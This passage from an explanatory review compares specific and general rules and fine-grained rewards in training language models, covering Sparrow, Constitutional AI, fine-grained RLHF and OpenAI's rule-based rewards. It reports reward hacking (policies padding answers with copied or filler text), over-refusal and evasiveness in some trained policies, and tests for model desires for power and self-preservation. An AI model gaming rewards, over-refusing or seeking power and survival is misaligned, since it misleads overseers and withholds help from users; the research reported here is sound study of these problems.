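DeepMind next tested whether specific labels make a better classifier. It used the 538 dialogues that targeted specific rules, with 70% for training and 30% for testing. It trained one classifier on a label for each rule and used the highest predicted violation probability as the overall prediction. It trained the other only on whether a dialogue had broken any rule. It then compared how well the two classifiers identified the test dialogues with a violation.

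The researchers report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen violating dialogue higher than a randomly chosen compliant one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Training data | Classifier with separate rules | General classifier |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Half of it | 0.81 | 0.69 |

The classifier with separate rules did better when trained on half the dialogues than the general one did when trained on all of them. Needing fewer dialogues matters when each one requires asking someone to provoke abusive or upsetting text. However, the two classifiers differed in design. The one with separate rules took the rule as text and output yes or no as text, so it could use what Chinchilla had already learned about the meaning of "threatening" or "insulting". The general one added a new output layer to Chinchilla and had to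 learn what counted as a violation from the labels. A general classifier that used a written question might have closed part of the gap. The size of the gap is also uncertain because the test set had only about 160 dialogues.

At least 19 of the dialogues that targeted the general rule exposed harms that no specific rule covered, all involving misinformation or the disclosure of dangerous information. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* gives the total number of dialogues targeting the general rule as 566 in one place and 540 in another, so these 19 made up between 3% and 4%. Letting raters object to anything they considered harmful thus produced direct evidence of the omitted attributes that worried Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. The Sparrow researchers suggest using a general rule in this way to find new specific ones.

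### Results of training Sparrow

The final agent, which used both reinforcement learning and reranking, broke the targeted rule in 8% of adversarial conversations. Raters also preferred its answers to those of the prompted Chinchilla baselines. People judged the violations, so the result doesn't depend on the rule classifier used to train the agent.

The 8% figure depends on the rule list. The evaluation covered 18 of the 23 rules, leaving out the general harm rule and the four on helpfulness, so the figure does not include harms that those 18 don't mention. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, did not change significantly.

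DeepMind also studied the rules' effect with an ablation, which removes parts of a system to see what each contributes. It trained policies with and without the rule reward, and with and without adversarial dialogues written by people and by another language model. It turned off search and reranking for all of these policies.

Training on preference alone made people like the responses much more but also increased rule violations. Adding either the rule reward or the adversarial dialogues lowered the violation rate. The policy trained with both broke the fewest rules, and people still clearly preferred it to the prompted baseline, though less often than they preferred the preference-only policy.

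This is reasonable evidence that the rule reward gives more control. It changed the behaviour it was supposed to change, but made responses less preferred, which the researchers describe as the usual tension between helpfulness and harmlessness. However, the rule grader added thousands of human labels as well as a separate score, so a single reward model trained on all the labels might have produced some of the same improvement. The ablation also turned the rules on or off together, so it did not test the researchers' argument that developers could later change the weight of one rule.

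Sparrow did no better than the baselines on the rules about stereotypes, microaggressions, insults, medical advice and legal advice. The researchers offer three explanations. Sparrow often found convincing web pages that supported medical claims or stereotypes. To protect its raters, the team had also collected less data on upsetting subjects. Many people who supplied preferences had never worked on the rule tasks, so they may have unknowingly chosen responses that broke rules.

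A shortage of data can't fully explain the failures. The team collected 546 ratings for the rule on stereotypes, 515 for microaggressions and 562 for insults. But threats and sexual aggression, which are not among the failures, had only 517 and 284, while medical and legal advice had more than 1,000 each. The explanation about preferences fits the reward better. If raters like confident medical answers, the preference score will favour them, and one rule among 23 may be too weak to prevent this.

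### Stereotypes across many answers

A rule about stereotypes applies to one response at a time. An agent could follow it in every conversation and still favour one group across thousands of them, for instance by rarely mentioning women when users ask about famous scientists. DeepMind tested for this with questions that have one answer that fits a stereotype and one that goes against it. Its bias score runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means an even balance between the two.

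On Winogender, which tests whether a model links pronouns to jobs in stereotyped ways, the score rose from 0.06 for the prompted model to 0.10 after reinforcement learning. On ambiguous BBQ questions, where the correct answer is "I don't know", the average score rose from 0.05 to 0.10, with increases in 10 of 11 categories. On the harder Winobias questions, both models were about 36 percentage points more accurate when the correct answer fitted the stereotype.

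The BBQ result has a fairly clear cause. For ambiguous questions, the score multiplies the bias of the answers that a model gives by the share of questions it wrongly answers:

$$s_{\text{ambiguous}} = (1-\text{accuracy}) \times s$$

Accuracy fell from 87% to 65% because the trained model was much less likely to answer that it didn't know. Dividing the average scores by the error rates gives a bias of roughly 0.4 per wrong answer before training and 0.3 after. This crude calculation suggests that the score rose because the model guessed more often, not because its guesses became more stereotyped.

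That looks like error redistribution. Raters reward an agent for answering, and training it to answer more also produces more unjustified answers. The experiment doesn't show whether the rules contributed, because it compared the prompted model with a policy trained on both preferences and rules. Either way, the stereotype rule did not prevent the increase.

DeepMind's experiments show that specific rules improved labels and a classifier on the dialogues tested. They do not show that specific rules produce a better policy than a general rule would, because DeepMind did not train a policy on the general harm rule alone.

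### One general principle in Constitutional AI

*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) came closer to a clean comparison of specific and general instructions. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a language model compares two responses using a written principle, and its choices replace human labels for training a preference model.

The researchers studied five traits that a model might express, including desires for power and self-preservation. They wrote four principles for each trait and drew one at random for each comparison. For the general version, they wrote nine differently worded principles for choosing the response that is better for humanity. They had the same language model judge the same pairs of responses using each set. The preference models trained on these judgments differed only in the principles used to label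 their training data.

This isolates the wording of the instructions better than DeepMind's experiment did. But each preference model gave a single score, even the one trained on specific principles, so the experiment tests whether specific instructions improve a grader but not whether several separate scores would do better than one.

On nine sets of questions about the traits, the specific preference model did slightly better on average. The general one nearly matched it on some traits but did poorly on the desire for a personal identity, where it rated the safer answer higher only about 60% of the time. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait is less closely connected to the good of humanity. The general principles worked well on the traits only in the largest model, which had 175 billion parameters.

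On broader tests, however, general preference models beat the specific one, both at picking the less harmful of two responses and on a mixed test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. As the specific models grew larger and better at recognising the five traits, their accuracy on ordinary harmfulness declined. The general model even detected conventional harm better than a model Anthropic had trained on human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness.

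Anthropic then trained three policies for 500 steps from the same starting model. The first learned only from general principles, the second from general principles and human judgements of helpfulness, and the third from human judgements of helpfulness and a conventional constitution about harm. In blind comparisons, crowdworkers found the second policy as helpful as the third and nearly as harmless. It also expressed much less interest in power or survival on 65 test questions. The specific preference model scored those answers. None of the policies had trained against it, but its labels came from the same kind of language model as theirs.

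The policy that learned only from general principles became evasive after about 250 steps. Crowdworkers rated it as less and less helpful, and eventually as less harmless too, because Anthropic had told them to mark down evasion when neither response was harmful. But it scored as the most harmless of the three on an automatic measure that did not penalise evasion. Over-refusal can therefore result from general principles as well as from long lists of rules.

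Anthropic did not train a policy on the specific preference model. The second and third policies are the nearest comparison, but their harm labels came from different prompts, and only the conventional version asked the labelling model to reason before choosing. The study's abstract concludes that detailed principles "still improve fine-grained control over specific types of harms". The evidence for this is how well the preference models recognised the traits; the study did not change one principle and observe the effect on a policy. *C3AI* (2025) pointed out that nobody had yet investigated how far a model trained this way follows a particular principle in its constitution.

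Kundu and colleagues also warn that a general principle leaves the model to interpret it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), which compares such principles to law, develops the objection. A model works out what "good for humanity" means from its training data, so it may favour viewpoints common in that data, and developers may find this hard to detect before release. A list of specific rules makes more of these interpretive choices visible, though someone still has to make them.

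### Language-model judges and separate criteria

Many newer rewards follow Anthropic in using a language model as the grader. Their value depends on whether the grader's ratings match people's more often on separate criteria than on overall quality, and the evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed.

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) asked model judges for an overall preference and for answers to narrower questions. The best judge, GPT-5-Thinking, agreed with the majority of human experts on overall preference 75.3% of the time. Across the judges, agreement was higher on whether a response addressed the requirements (78–84%) and lower on whether it was clear how to carry out the proposal (50–66%).

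These percentages include agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa, which *Judge's Verdict* (2025) uses to find judges that resemble human raters, removes it:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

*Pₒ* is the observed agreement and *Pₑ* is the agreement expected by chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro's raw agreement on overall preference was 73.9%, almost the same as GPT-5-Thinking's, but its kappa was 0.27, compared with 0.44 for GPT-5-Thinking. On some criteria, Claude 4 Sonnet had a negative kappa, meaning it agreed with people less often than expected by chance. The judges were also stricter than experts on individual rubric items, marking as satisfied only 22–49% of the items that experts did.

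Other studies find the same difference between kinds of criteria. *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026) had people and models rate explanations of software failures. The people and models agreed well on whether an explanation identified the cause and suggested a useful action, but poorly on whether it was brief enough. People also disagreed with one another about brevity. The study used only 24 explanations and 12 participants. *Beyond One Path* (2026) scored 296 actions by AI agents, and a judge matched two annotators better on an attempt's grounding and detail than on its originality. Neither study collected an overall rating, so they show only that some criteria are easier to judge consistently than others.

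Overall ratings also have problems, including inconsistency and frequent ties. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) asked models to rate the same response ten times. Even the most consistent models gave their most common rating only 70–80% of the time. Llama 70B scored the response that GPT-4 preferred higher in 50.1% of pairs, or 92.6% including ties. The last two figures measure agreement with GPT-4, not with people.

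If narrow questions solved these problems, adding a checklist should make a judge more accurate. Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, with eight judges and six methods of generating checklists. They compared never using a checklist, always using one, and using one only when a judge's repeated verdicts were inconsistent.

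When judges chose between two responses, six of the eight models were least accurate without a checklist. Using checklists selectively made a statistically significant difference in 20 of 48 combinations of judge and checklist method. When judges instead rated single responses from 1 to 5, selective use made no significant difference in any of the 48 combinations. No method of writing checklists was consistently the best.

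The human labels may partly explain this split. Annotators agreed more than 90% of the time on the paired responses, but the correlation between their ratings of single responses was only 0.35 on the easier tasks and 0.52 on the harder ones. When annotators disagree, it is hard to tell from their ratings which judge is more accurate. Furuhashi and colleagues found that even checklist items with little relation to human scores often matched criteria that people had written, and they suggest that the human ratings may have been inconsistent. Their judges also gave the final verdict themselves after answering the checklist items, so the experiment doesn't show how well a score computed from those answers would have done.

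*Judge Anything* (2025) found the opposite pattern in models that judge images, audio and video as well as text. Rubrics and checklists generally improved ratings of single responses, but choices between two responses either did not improve or became less accurate. The paper also found that people's ratings of separate qualities were fairly independent of their overall verdicts, while models' ratings depended more on an overall impression.

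Psychologists have long called this tendency in people the halo effect. In a decomposed reward, it would make the errors on different criteria correlate. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) therefore has its judges consider one criterion at a time in its main tests. Separate prompts stop a judge's verdict on one criterion from influencing the next. But the judge still reads the same response each time, so fluency could raise the score on every criterion.

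## Labelling each kind of error separately: a human-evaluated training comparison

Better labels are useful only if they lead to a better policy. In 2023, Wu and colleagues trained one policy on labelled errors and another on the same workers' overall preferences, then asked people to judge both.

### What the raters marked

The task was to answer an ambiguous factual question in a short paragraph, using Wikipedia passages supplied with it. The researchers fine-tuned T5-large, a model with 770 million parameters, on 1,000 human-written answers and had it answer about 3,350 more questions. Fifteen workers, whom the team selected through a qualification test, marked the errors in those answers. The team then trained a grader for each of three kinds of error:

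| Kind of error | Unit scored | Agreement between two workers | Accuracy of the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text | Sub-sentence | 83% | 69.6% |
| False or unverifiable statement | Sentence | 92% | 77.8% |
| Missing information | Whole answer | 85% | 70.9%, choosing between two answers |

A sub-sentence is a stretch of text that ends at a comma, a semicolon or the end of a sentence. Workers seldom marked exactly the same words, but they usually agreed on whether a sub-sentence or sentence contained an error, so the researchers trained the graders at those levels.

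The factuality grader is weaker than its 77.8% accuracy suggests. About 68% of its training sentences contained no error, so a grader that never reported one would be right roughly 68% of the time on similar data. Workers also did not check whether irrelevant text was true, and the researchers excluded sentences whose only fault was irrelevance from this grader's training. The grader still had to score such sentences when the policy wrote them.

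Training treated unmarked text as free of errors, which is risky because raters can miss errors or stop early. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators highlighted what they liked and disliked and also chose between whole responses. Their highlights varied widely, but the paper notes that annotators who leave a passage unmarked may still agree with those who marked it. Wu and colleagues reduced this problem by telling workers to mark every error they found.

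The researchers derived the labels for missing information from the workers' corrections. Each worker rewrote the answer to fix its errors, and the researchers identified the passage sentences that the corrected version used. They then scored new answers by how well each covered those sentences, which gave them 6,821 pairs in which one answer was more complete. A grader trained on these pairs picked the more complete answer 70.9% of the time. A grader trained on 14,981 overall preferences picked the preferred answer only 57.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

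Wu and colleagues take the gap as support for their intuition that overall quality is more ambiguous and subjective than a single kind of error. However, a fixed procedure produced the completeness labels, while people made each preference judgement, so some of the gap may come from more consistent labelling rather than from the narrower question.

### Rewards given during the answer

The policy receives a reward each time it finishes a unit that one of the graders scores. For the token (a word or part of a word) at position *t*, the reward is:

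$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{3}\sum_{j=1}^{L_k} \mathbb{1}(t=T_j^k)\, w_k R_k(x,y,j) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_0(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here *k* is the grader, *Lₖ* is the number of units it scores, and *Tⱼᵏ* is the position where unit *j* ends. 𝟙 equals 1 at that position and 0 elsewhere. The last term is the usual KL penalty, applied to each token *aₜ* given the text before it, *sₜ*. The relevance and factuality graders output +1 for no error and −1 for an error, while the completeness grader outputs a score with no fixed range. In the main experiment the weights were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness.

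Suppose a user asks who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, and the policy answers: "Robert Borden held the office until 1920, and he was born in Nova Scotia. Arthur Meighen then held it until 1926." Borden's birthplace is irrelevant, and the second sentence is false because Meighen lost office in 1921 and returned only briefly in 1926. If the completeness grader gives the answer 0.2, the rewards before the KL penalty are:

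| Text just finished | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "… until 1920," | +0.3 | | | +0.30 |
| "… in Nova Scotia." | −0.3 | +0.5 | | +0.20 |
| "… until 1926." | +0.3 | −0.5 | +0.06 | −0.14 |

The total is 0.36. A preference grader would give only one number, after the last word.

The formula adds up the scores of all the units, so it also rewards length. A true, relevant sentence with no commas adds 0.8. A true but irrelevant one still adds 0.2, because it gains 0.5 for being true and loses 0.3 for being irrelevant. If the irrelevant sentence has two sub-sentences, it lowers the total by 0.1. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) avoids this incentive by averaging its factuality scores over the steps of a response, so that extra true steps cannot keep raising the total.

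### The comparison with preference training

Both policies began from the same fine-tuned T5 model, and the workers judged each policy's answers to 200 test questions. Both kinds of training greatly reduced factual errors, and the fine-grained policy made fewer than the preference policy. The preference policy also produced more irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text than the starting model, but the fine-grained policy did not.

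The graders' own scores roughly indicate the size of these differences. The graders flagged 25.1% of the starting model's sentences as false, compared with 21.9% after preference training and 18.4% after fine-grained training. For irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent sub-sentences, the figures were 48.7%, 51.8% and 48.7%. The fine-grained policy had trained against these graders, which gives it an advantage on this measure, but the systems ranked in a similar order on the workers' labels.

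Workers found the fine-grained policy's answer more complete than the preference policy's in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%, with the rest tied. They judged it better overall in 30.5% of cases (61) and worse in 24.5% (49), with the other 45% tied. If the two policies were equally good, an overall gap at least this large would arise by chance nearly 30% of the time, compared with about 1% for the gap in completeness. The study therefore gives good evidence that the fine-grained policy's answers were more complete, but only weak evidence that people preferred them overall.

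Even a draw would be notable, because the preference policy had trained on this kind of judgement. It probably did not win because its grader was only 57.2% accurate and so provided little useful guidance. A better preference grader might have reversed the result. However, *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) tested more than 20 reward models and found that they still judged long responses poorly, and that their performance depended on the response's length and where the error was.

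*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) reused the dataset and the same three kinds of grader, and found that more accurate graders did not always produce better T5 policies. The accuracy gap between 70.9% and 57.2% therefore does not by itself explain why one policy did better.

The two training runs also differed in ways unrelated to the feedback. The KL penalty's strength was 0.3 for the fine-grained policy and 0.2 for the preference policy. Another setting, which controls how far back in the text a reward has influence, was 0.95 for one and 0.99 for the other. The researchers searched the same range of settings for both, which is a reasonable way to treat them equally. But they also tuned the grader weights, which is not possible with a single score, and the completeness grader benefited from the workers' corrected answers.

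### Detoxification and the timing of rewards

Wu and colleagues ran a second experiment with only one kind of error, toxicity. They trained GPT-2 large to continue prompts that often lead it to produce offensive text. Perspective, an automatic service, scored the text from 0 (not toxic) to 1 (toxic). One policy received a single reward for the finished text, equal to 1 minus its toxicity score. The other received a reward after each sentence, equal to how much that sentence lowered the score, so the reward was negative if the score rose.

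Writing *P* for the toxicity score and *y*₁…*y*ⱼ for the first *j* sentences, the rewards for a text of *L* sentences add up to:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{L}\big[P(y_1 \ldots y_{j-1}) - P(y_1 \ldots y_j)\big] = P(\text{empty text}) - P(y)$$

The intermediate scores cancel when the sentence rewards are added. Suppose a text scores 0.1 after its first sentence and 0.6 after its second, and empty text scores zero. The sentence rewards are −0.1 and −0.5, for a total of −0.6, while the single reward is 0.4. The two totals differ by 1 for every text, so both schemes rank finished texts identically and differ only in when the policy receives the reward.

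Rewarding the model after each sentence reduced toxicity more than giving it a single reward. The researchers generated four continuations of each prompt, took the highest toxicity score and averaged it over the prompts. This average was 0.192 for the original GPT-2, 0.130 with the single reward and 0.081 with sentence rewards. Toxicity also fell faster during training with sentence rewards. Perplexity, a measure of how surprising another language model finds the text, was lower with sentence rewards (9.77 against 11.75), which suggests more fluent writing.

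Part of the improvement may come from a weaker KL penalty, which was 0.1 for the policy with sentence rewards and 0.3 for the other. In the researchers' hyperparameter search, a weaker penalty went with lower toxicity and higher perplexity. They chose the two settings to make fluency similar, but the policy with the weaker penalty still produced more fluent text, so the penalty probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. Perspective scored the text in both training and evaluation, so the experiment cannot rule out that the policy learned to exploit Perspective's errors.

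This result shows that some of the gain in question answering could come from giving rewards earlier. It doesn't test splitting by kind of error, because there was only one grader. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) supports the earlier-reward explanation. It spread a single preference score over the words of a response, using the reward model's attention weights to set each word's share. The paper proves that this leaves the best policy unchanged, and in its experiments training became faster and more stable. Spreading the score equally over the words could also help.

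The size of the text unit being scored also matters. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025) compared a grader that scores meaningful segments with one that scores individual tokens. In its example of repetitive text, the segment grader gave the repeated sentences low rewards, while the token grader still rewarded parts of them highly. *Text2Grad* (2025) attaches written criticism to the phrases it concerns and turns it into rewards for those phrases. It reports better results than single-score training on summarisation, code and question answering, but its policies received both more detailed feedback and more precisely located rewards.

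Separating the effects in question answering would require training another policy with the same three graders but giving it their combined score only at the end of each response, which Wu and colleagues did not do.

### Changing the weights

The evidence on control is more direct. The researchers changed the weight on relevance, kept the other two fixed, and trained a new policy at each setting:

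| Relevance weight | Average length | Sub-sentences judged relevant | Sentences judged true | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 75 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.231 |
| 0.3 | 99 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 |
| 0.2 | 110 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.241 |

A higher weight on relevance produced shorter, more relevant answers, as intended. The researchers also read the answers to 30 questions, and the answers to 24 of them followed the same pattern. However, the share of true sentences also changed by 10 percentage points, although the weight on factuality stayed the same. The developer could use the relevance weight to balance brevity against detail, but could not adjust relevance alone.

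Wu and colleagues suggest that penalising irrelevance makes the policy less likely to draw on the passages, which leads to more false statements. Some of the change also has a simpler explanation. More than 80% of the factual errors workers marked were in direct answers to the question, while background sentences were mostly accurate. Adding background therefore raises the share of true sentences even if the number of false ones stays the same. If sentences have the same average length at all three settings, the shortest answers contain about as many false sentences as the medium ones, and the longest contain about 15% fewer. On that rough estimate, the medium answers look more truthful than the short ones mainly because they contain more background.

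This gives developers control, but it also redistributes errors. They can choose brief answers with more omissions or thorough answers with more irrelevant detail. The main comparison looks less like redistribution, because the fine-grained policy did better than the preference policy on all three kinds of error. An increase in some other kind of error could still explain why the overall verdict was so close.

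Each new set of weights needed another training run. *Bone Soups* (2025) and *Merge and Guide* (2025) reuse the three graders to study a form of control that takes less compute. It is based on model merging, which combines the parameters of several trained models. *Merge and Guide* also adjusts the model's output during generation.

### Removing one grader

The researchers then removed each grader in turn and tested the resulting policies on a separate set of questions. Rouge measures how much an answer's wording overlaps with a human-written one, and no policy had trained on Rouge scores.

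| Graders used | Average length | Judged relevant | Judged true | Completeness score | Rouge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 102 | 51.6% | 82.5% | 0.266 | 44.3 |
| No relevance grader | 179 | 24.9% | 77.1% | 0.742 | 38.5 |
| No factuality grader | 78 | 71.6% | 64.0% | −0.177 | 43.2 |
| No completeness grader | 94 | 56.5% | 79.9% | 0.123 | 43.6 |

Without the relevance grader, answers grew from about 102 to 179 in average length. When asked how much it cost to raise the wrecked cruise ship Costa Concordia, this policy described the accident and the salvage, then gave the total cost of the disaster twice. It had learned to copy large amounts of text from the passages. Without a penalty for irrelevance, the reward formula gives 0.5 for every true sentence, so copying is an easy way to collect reward while also covering the missing information. Answer length was capped at 200, so some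 answers might otherwise have been longer.

The completeness score nearly tripled while Rouge fell by almost six points. This looks like reward hacking, though Rouge is a crude measure that penalises any text unlike the human answer. The lower share of true sentences is harder to explain, since copied text should usually be accurate. Perhaps the factuality grader, which was trained on much shorter answers, scored these long ones incorrectly.

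Removing the factuality grader had the opposite effect: the policy answered directly and used the passages less. In an answer about the Costa Concordia, it said that raising the ship cost $2 billion, but the passage gave that figure for the whole disaster, including compensation and scrapping. Removing the completeness grader made less difference; the answers were somewhat shorter and omitted useful background.

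Removing a grader worsened the quality it measured in every case, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theory of omitted attributes would suggest. The graders also conflicted when all three were used. Relevance rose for about 250 steps and then declined, while completeness fell and then recovered. Wu and colleagues conclude that the graders both compete with and complement one another. The competition was useful because the relevance grader limited the padding that the other two rewarded.

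### Factuality rewards in 2025 and 2026

A similar problem appeared in newer models that reason before answering. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) combined rewards for the share of claims that evidence supports, the number of supported claims and relevance to the question. Rewarding only the share of supported claims raised that share by 24.7 percentage points, but the trained model's responses won only 43.5% of comparisons with the untrained model's. The paper attributes this to the model hacking the reward with less relevant facts. Adding the relevance reward brought the win rate to 54.4%, and the share of supported claims still rose by 23.1 points.

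Another training run put much more weight on detail. The resulting model made 88% more factual claims than the untrained one and was still 22 points more accurate, but its win rate dropped to 45.7%, even though the relevance reward was still in place. The relevance reward therefore helps only while its weight is large enough to offset the other rewards.

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce this method and four other ways of training models to be factual, but could not fully reproduce any of the five. With the three-part reward, the share of supported claims in biographies rose only from 35.8% to 36.9%, and the number of supported claims per response fell from 12.1 to 10.9. This is a weak test of the original, because the team used about a tenth of the published amount of training and updated only a small set of added parameters.

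The reward score rose with the number of "filler" claims, which are true but do not address the question, because the factuality term outweighed the relevance term. Amatya and colleagues accidentally left the relevance term out of their first run, and adding it back made little difference. They conclude that a model can exploit this reward by adding filler, and 36% of the trained model's biographies contained some. But the other methods that produced long answers had filler in up to 46% of biographies, so there is little sign that this reward caused more of it.

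*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) guards against such problems by adding an overall preference score and a length penalty to its factuality rewards. The preference score is meant to protect readability and general quality, which the factuality graders do not measure.

Relevance is difficult to grade. When two of the researchers on the reproduction study checked claims by hand, they agreed with the automatic relevance filter on 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed, so its counts of filler are probably too high. Wu and colleagues had found the same weakness in 2023. All 20 of the relevance grader's mistakes they examined concerned background information that some readers might find useful and others might consider a digression.

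## Rules graded by a language model: OpenAI's comparison with human safety data

Wu and colleagues needed people to mark errors in thousands of answers before they could train their graders. At OpenAI in 2024, Mu and colleagues replaced most of this kind of labelling with a language model that answers yes-or-no questions about each response. Their rule-based rewards cover only when a chatbot should refuse a request and how it should word the refusal. The team compared the resulting policy with one trained on human safety ratings.

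### From a safety policy to yes-or-no questions

The method starts from a content policy, which defines unsafe requests, and a behaviour policy, which matches each kind of request to one of three types of response. For their experiments, the researchers wrote a simplified content policy on erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. In each area they included safe requests close to the boundary with unsafe ones, such as classifying a hateful text, so that training would also penalise refusing them.

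| Response type | Example request | Ideal response |
|---|---|---|
| Hard refusal | Write a malware program | A brief apology and a statement that the model cannot help, with nothing added |
| Soft refusal | A user asks for a painless way to die | An apology that acknowledges the user's feelings, encouragement to seek help, and no methods |
| Comply | Summarise a news article about a crime | A complete and accurate answer |

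OpenAI's researchers broke the behaviour policy into 21 propositions, such as whether the response contains judgmental language, cites a safety policy or includes disallowed content. The same proposition can count for or against a response. For example, encouraging the user to seek professional help is required in a soft refusal but is a flaw in a hard refusal.

The reward therefore depends on labelling each request correctly before the grader reads the response, and OpenAI assigned these labels automatically. People agreed with the automatic label for 85% of the training prompts labelled "comply" and 90% of those labelled "hard refusal". For the other 15% of the "comply" prompts (about 430 of 2,855), the rules rewarded the policy for answering requests that people thought it should decline.

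The grader was a language model that OpenAI had fine-tuned only to be helpful, because such a model identified disallowed content more precisely. For each proposition, it received a description of the relevant policy and a few worked examples, and had to answer "yes" or "no". The researchers used the probabilities it gave to those two words to estimate how likely the proposition was to be true. They tuned the prompts by hand against 518 responses they had labelled themselves, whereas Sparrow's rule classifier needed thousands of labelled conversations.

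### Turning the answers into a reward

The propositions define five classes of response. An "ideal" response has every desired trait and no undesired one, while a "minimum acceptable style" response may have some flaws of style. An "unacceptable" response does the wrong thing without containing disallowed content, an "illogical" one doesn't follow from the conversation, and a "disallowed" one contains unsafe material. The method estimates the probability of each class by multiplying the probabilities of the relevant propositions, then rescales the five results to add up to 1. This treats the propositions as independent, an assumption Wang and colleagues also needed for their transformed rewards.

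The rule-based reward is a weighted sum, which OpenAI adds to the score of a reward model trained only on judgements of helpfulness:

$$R_{\text{tot}}(x,y) = R_{\text{rm}}(x,y) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \, \phi_i(x,y)$$

Here $R_{\text{rm}}$ is the helpfulness score, and each φᵢ is the probability of a proposition or of a class. There are 20 of these probabilities for hard refusals, 23 for soft refusals and 18 for requests the policy should answer.

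Mu and colleagues usually fitted the weights to data, but they also tried setting them by hand on the five classes alone: 1 for ideal, 1/3 for minimum acceptable style, −1/3 for unacceptable and illogical, and −1 for disallowed. The hand-set weights make the arithmetic easy to follow. Suppose a user asks for malware and the grader is certain of each response's class. With made-up helpfulness scores, four responses would earn:

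| Response | Class | Class weight | Helpfulness score | Total | Total with weights × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: brief apology, cannot help | Ideal | 1 | 0.5 | 1.50 | 10.5 |
| B: the same, but cites a safety policy | Minimum acceptable style | 1/3 | 0.8 | 1.13 | 4.1 |
| C: refuses and scolds the user | Unacceptable | −1/3 | 1.0 | 0.67 | −2.3 |
| D: writes the malware | Disallowed | −1 | 3.0 | 2.00 | −7.0 |

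D ranks first with the original weights because its helpfulness score outweighs the penalty for disallowed content. With weights ten times as large, all four rank in the right order. When the grader is unsure, each weight applies in proportion to the probability the grader assigns. If it gave B a 0.7 probability of minimum acceptable style and a 0.3 probability of being unacceptable, B's rule reward would fall from 0.33 to 0.13.

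To find weights that are large enough without guessing, the researchers minimised a hinge loss. For every pair in which response *yₐ* should rank above *y_b*, it penalises the reward unless *yₐ* leads by at least 1:

$$\mathcal{L}(w) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,\,y_a,\,y_b)\in D} \max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(x,y_b) - R_{\text{tot}}(x,y_a)\big)$$

In the example, A should beat D but trails it by 0.5, so that pair adds 1.5 to the sum. Multiplying the class weights by 4.5 gives totals of 5.0, 2.3, −0.5 and −1.5. Every response then leads the next by at least 1, and the loss is zero. Larger weights would not reduce the loss further, and the fitting procedure penalizes them. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* explains that the weights should stay small so that the rules enforce the safety ranking but otherwise let the helpfulness model guide matters such as writing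 style. The real procedure fits each weight separately instead of using one multiplier.

The rankings come from synthetic data. For each of about 6,700 prompts, the researchers had a model write four responses of known quality. When the prompt called for a hard refusal, the four were a perfect refusal, two flawed refusals and a response containing the disallowed content. They also fine-tuned the policy on the perfect responses before reinforcement learning. Fitting so few weights takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per category were enough.

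### How accurate the grader was

Mu and colleagues tested graders of four sizes, the largest comparable to GPT-4. They measured how often each grader judged a proposition correctly and how often the resulting total reward ranked a flawed response above the ideal one.

| Grader | Training compute, relative to the largest | Propositions judged correctly | Ranking errors, hard refusal | Ranking errors, soft refusal | Ranking errors, comply |
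|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra small | 0.001% | 43.8% | 5.2% | 23.2% | 32.7% |
| Small | 0.1% | 68.1% | 0.9% | 3.5% | 17.3% |
| Medium | 0.5% | 74.8% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 5.4% |
| Large | 100% | 93.6% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1.5% |

The smallest grader judged the propositions less accurately than chance, yet the reward built on it misranked only 5.2% of hard-refusal pairs. This is probably because fitting the reward's weights can give a negative weight to a proposition that the grader consistently gets wrong. The measured error rate may also be too low. The researchers used the rules themselves, along with other filters, to check that each synthetic response had its intended traits, and replaced those that failed. Responses that the rules misclassified were therefore less likely to be in the test.

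The largest grader's accuracy varied widely around the 93.6% average. It was right 99.6% of the time about threatening language but only 82.9% about whether a response fully complied. Its 96.9% on disallowed content is less impressive than it looks. The two smallest graders scored 7.4% and 92.5% on that proposition, and their scores on several others also add up to about 100%, probably because one answered "yes" to nearly everything and the other "no". If so, giving the same answer every time would have been right about 92.5% of the time, and the largest grader eliminated only a little over half of the remaining errors. The researchers had also tuned the prompts on the same responses they used to measure accuracy.

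When Mu and colleagues trained policies with graders of different sizes, safety stayed about the same, but policies trained with smaller graders refused more safe requests. They suggest that a small grader mostly rewards refusal, so the policy learns to refuse well without learning which requests to accept. The same rules can therefore cause or reduce over-refusal, depending on the model that applies them.

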